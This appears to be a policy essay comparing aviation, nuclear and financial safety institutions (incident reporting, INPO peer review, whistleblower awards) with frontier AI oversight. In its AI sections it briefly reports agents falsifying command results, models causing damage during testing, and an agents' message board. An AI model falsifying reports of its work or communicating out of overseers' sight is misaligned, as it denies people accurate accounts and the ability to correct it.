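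US airlines have had to run a safety management system since 2018. In April 2024 the FAA (2024) extended the rule to charter and commuter airlines, air tour operators and some manufacturers, and required organisations with such a system to share information about hazards with each other. NBAA (2024), a business aviation association, says the extension covers almost 1,850 charter and commuter operators and more than 700 air tour providers. AIN (2024) reports that operators have until 28 May 2027 to declare that they comply.

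On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The airline that operated the jet had a safety management system, and pilots had been reporting close calls with helicopters for years. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, lists how often several data sources had recorded encounters in the area:

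| Source | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 2020–2024 | About 1.5 |
| Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an arriving or departing airplane, from radar | 2018–2025 | 5.6 |
| Collision-avoidance commands in airplane cockpits within ten nautical miles | 2023–2025 | About 15 |
| Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 390 |

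These sources measure different things, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But the voluntary reports revealed the hazard, and the automatic data could have shown how common it was. Before the accident, the FAA had not used its radar data to track such encounters. Its software flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport in three years. The staff who reviewed them mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as a near collision.

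Control tower employees had identified the place where the aircraft later collided as dangerous and had proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but met resistance inside the FAA. Most helicopter operators did not know that they were setting off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. According to Homendy, the Army did not take part in the main data-sharing programme.

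Even an industry with good incident reporting can fail to act on what it learns. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures of oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (Daleo, 2026) describes a National Academies study that found some of the hazards remained almost two years later.

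### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had made a similar mistake but caught it in time, and nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

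After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes specialists from other companies, who can recognise shortcuts they have seen at their own plants. They watch people work, interview staff, check records and compare what they find with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the result to the company's chief executive. At a yearly meeting, the industry's chief executives also hear how their plants compare, but the public doesn't see the grades.

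In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, Joseph Rees argues that this works because an accident at one plant threatens them all. Part of that threat is financial. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator has to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The limit set in 2023 is about $158 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors could owe about $1.58 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums.

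The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also puts pressure on plant operators, because it can shut a plant down. In 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the company's board an unusually harsh letter, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer review probably had more effect this time because the regulator had already stopped the plant from earning money.

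In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years, and neither government inspectors nor reviewers from INPO, the industry's own oversight body, had stopped it.

### From Sarbanes-Oxley to Dodd-Frank

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud. The act also requires a committee of each company's board to set up an anonymous channel for complaints about accounting. Employees who suffer retaliation complain first to the Department of Labor.

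Employees who filed retaliation complaints under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act nearly always lost at first. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6 per cent of the initial cases and 6.5 per cent of the appeals. Many lost on technical grounds, for example because they missed the 90-day deadline or worked for a subsidiary that the Department of Labor thought the law did not cover.

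After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 doubled that deadline and added financial rewards for whistleblowers. Someone whose original information leads to more than $1 million in sanctions gets between 10 and 30 per cent of what the government collects. They can stay anonymous if a lawyer files the tip for them.

The SEC received 3,001 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2012 and 24,980 in the year to September 2024, although two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips. In the 2024 period, it paid 47 people a total of $255 million, an average of about $5.4 million each. Its largest award so far was $279 million, in 2023.

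Most tips to the SEC's whistleblower program earn nothing, and successful whistleblowers often wait years because the SEC has to win the case and settle competing claims before it pays. People who have lost their jobs may not be able to wait that long. Awards also depend on a penalty, so the program rewards reports of violations much more than warnings about what could go wrong.

Regulators also need staff who can assess tips competently, which whistleblower awards do not provide. From 2000 onwards, the analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned the SEC that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, but Madoff carried on until 2008.

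### What the studies found

The evidence that safety management systems prevent disasters is thin. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, found 37 relevant studies among 2,009 articles. Only 14 were about systems meant to prevent rare catastrophes, and the rest were about workplace injuries. Nineteen of the 37 used objective measures, such as accidents or employees' behaviour, and several of those found significantly lower accident rates at organisations with a certified system. The other 18 mostly asked people how safe they thought their workplace was.

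Thomas concludes that the systems appear to reduce accidents, but the studies differed on which parts matter most. Companies that already take safety seriously may also be more likely to get certified, so certification could be a sign of good management rather than its cause. *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management systems*, an earlier review by the Institute for Work & Health, found too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

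Better studies are difficult because accidents are rare. Suppose a safety management system halves an airline's yearly chance of a fatal accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Over ten years, twenty airlines without the system would have about two fatal accidents, and twenty with it would have about one. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The ATSB is now studying the systems again because recent investigations found significant problems in how operators use them, according to its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*.

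The safety trend is clearer in nuclear power, but there is no comparison group. American reactors each shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the 2000s. Every operator joined INPO at about the same time, while the government was also rewriting its rules, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO's peer reviews. The causes are also hard to separate in aviation. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* attributes the industry's safety to a combination of technology, operating practices, regulation and a professional workforce.

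Researchers know more about what incident reporting systems miss than about how much harm they prevent. Ali Sari and colleagues (2007) compared a British hospital's reporting system with a detailed review of 1,006 patients' records. Together the two methods found 324 safety incidents, of which staff had reported about 17 per cent. As at Reagan National, voluntary reports were a poor measure of how often incidents happened. They can still show why an incident happened, which is often unclear from a radar track or a patient's chart.

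Whistleblower awards have the best evidence, though it comes from cases of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in healthcare, where the law often rewards people who reveal fraud against the government, and 14 per cent elsewhere. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, pushed out or given a significantly different job.

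Berger and Lee (2022) used a stronger design in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* Some companies already faced whistleblower rewards under state laws, so the 2010 act changed less for them. Compared with those companies, the newly exposed ones became 12 to 22 per cent less likely to commit accounting fraud. The result depends on the two groups otherwise following similar trends, and on an imperfect measure of fraud. It is still better evidence of prevention than exists for the other practices. But unlike accounting fraud, most of the dangers that worry AI researchers are neither common enough to count nor clearly illegal.

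### AI developers compared

| Institution | Older industries | Frontier AI | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Pilots, airlines and reactors need a licence, which the regulator can suspend | The state laws in force or about to start require no licence | Risk registers carry over, but no regulator makes permission to operate depend on a good one |
| Independent recipient for reports | NASA cannot punish anyone | Reports go to governments that also enforce the rules | Confidential incident reporting lacks its main support |
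| Shared technical standards | The FAA grades runway incidents on one scale of severity | Developers mostly write their own thresholds | Registers and incident reports need common definitions |
| Accident statistics | Regulators publish counts, and know how many flights took place | Counts rarely come with the number of agent runs | Forecasting carries over for frequent events but lacks base rates for disasters |
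| Number of firms | Thousands of aircraft operators; more than 50 nuclear sites | About a dozen companies with published frameworks | Anonymous reporting needs changing; peer review could carry over |
| Staff paid in equity | Pilots and reactor operators earn mainly salaries | Researchers may hold millions of dollars in shares they cannot freely sell | Protected reporting needs changing |
| Outside access | Government inspectors work at every nuclear plant, and the NTSB can demand evidence | Mostly by contract or invitation, until Illinois's audits begin in 2028 | Incident investigation lacks support |
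| Harm before release | Passengers board only after the FAA has certified the aircraft | Models can cause damage during testing, as they did in July 2026 | All four practices carry over, but have to start during training |

NASA's reporting system would need a different incentive to work for AI. It works partly because the FAA can waive a penalty it would otherwise impose on the pilot. AI researchers hold no licence for a regulator to suspend, and they fear punishment by their employer. An AI version would have to prevent employers from punishing people who report, and might offer companies lower fines for reporting promptly. A standards agency with no power to fine anyone, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, could run it in NASA's place.

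Because there are so few frontier developers, a detailed report could also reveal which company it came from. To prevent this, the agency could wait several months, combine similar cases and describe the hazard but not the event, though an urgent alert leaves less time for these steps.

Aviation also lacks some common definitions. The United States has no standard measure of when two aircraft are "too close", according to Homendy, and the NTSB wants the FAA to create one, along with a public database. AI developers need a similar definition of losing control of an agent. They also need a scale of severity, because a single total can hide a rise in the most serious incidents. *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the number of runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway by mistake, fell slightly in 2025, but the most serious ones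 rose by 44 per cent.

Peer review can work with only a few firms, so it may suit AI better than anonymous reporting does. But most of the utilities that founded INPO had regional monopolies at the time, and each had little to lose by letting another utility's engineers inspect its plants. An OpenAI researcher who inspected Anthropic would see a direct competitor's secrets. Independent evaluators could do most of the inspecting instead, with retired employees providing inside knowledge.

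AI developers also lack the shared liability that gives nuclear operators a reason to care about each other's safety. If ten developers each had to pay up to $1 billion after a catastrophe caused by any of them, each would want to know how the other nine tested their models. Shared liability might also give them a reason to keep quiet about each other's failures, which is why the private grades that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives nuclear plants work best alongside a regulator with its own inspectors.

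Whistleblower awards would need the most adjustment. The largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a single fine would fall just short of Dodd-Frank's threshold. An award of 10 per cent would match the $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked only if the company paid $17 million. Equity can also discourage reporting even without retaliation. A researcher with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if an honest report delayed a launch and reduced the company's value by a tenth. Paying safety staff more in cash and less in equity would reduce that loss, but protecting their vested shares would not prevent it.

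Nuclear power is a better model than aviation for managing harm that AI systems could cause before release. A reactor is dangerous from the moment it runs, whether or not anyone buys its electricity, so operators need permission before they load the fuel. The closest equivalent for AI would be an outside check before a company starts a large training run or a hacking test with the safeguards off.

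### Does the analogy mislead?

The Frontier Model Forum lists several ways AI differs from these industries. A reactor has one purpose, while a frontier model has many uses, and the same knowledge of biology can help design a drug or a weapon. Aviation's risk management deals mainly with unintentional failures, whereas AI developers also have to plan for deliberate misuse.

AI models also change much faster than aircraft. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one flight can prevent an accident years later. A developer may replace a model within months, and the new one may fail in a different way. Some of OpenAI's agents also falsified command results, which aircraft don't do with their flight data. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most risk management standards for AI predate frontier models, and that some emerging safety practices may undermine established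 methods.

These are good reasons not to copy the older industries' numerical safety targets. No AI developer has the failure records to promise less than one catastrophe per billion hours of use. But they are weaker reasons to reject the institutions, which mostly deal with the people who work with the technology. United's pilots knew about the approach to Dulles, Davis-Besse's operators knew about the valve, and one team at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board in May. In each case somebody had to pass the warning on, which is much the same task in any of these industries.

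Evidence from finance also addresses part of the objection about misuse, because whistleblower awards seem to deter some fraudsters even though fraudsters adapt to the rules and hide what they are doing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws a similar lesson from consumer products and energy, where companies' own expertise was useful but outsiders also had to verify their safety claims.

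The reply is less convincing for catastrophes that come without warning. If the first serious AI accident is too large to learn from, developers will have to rely on near misses alone, and years of near misses at Reagan National did not prevent the midair collision there in January 2025.
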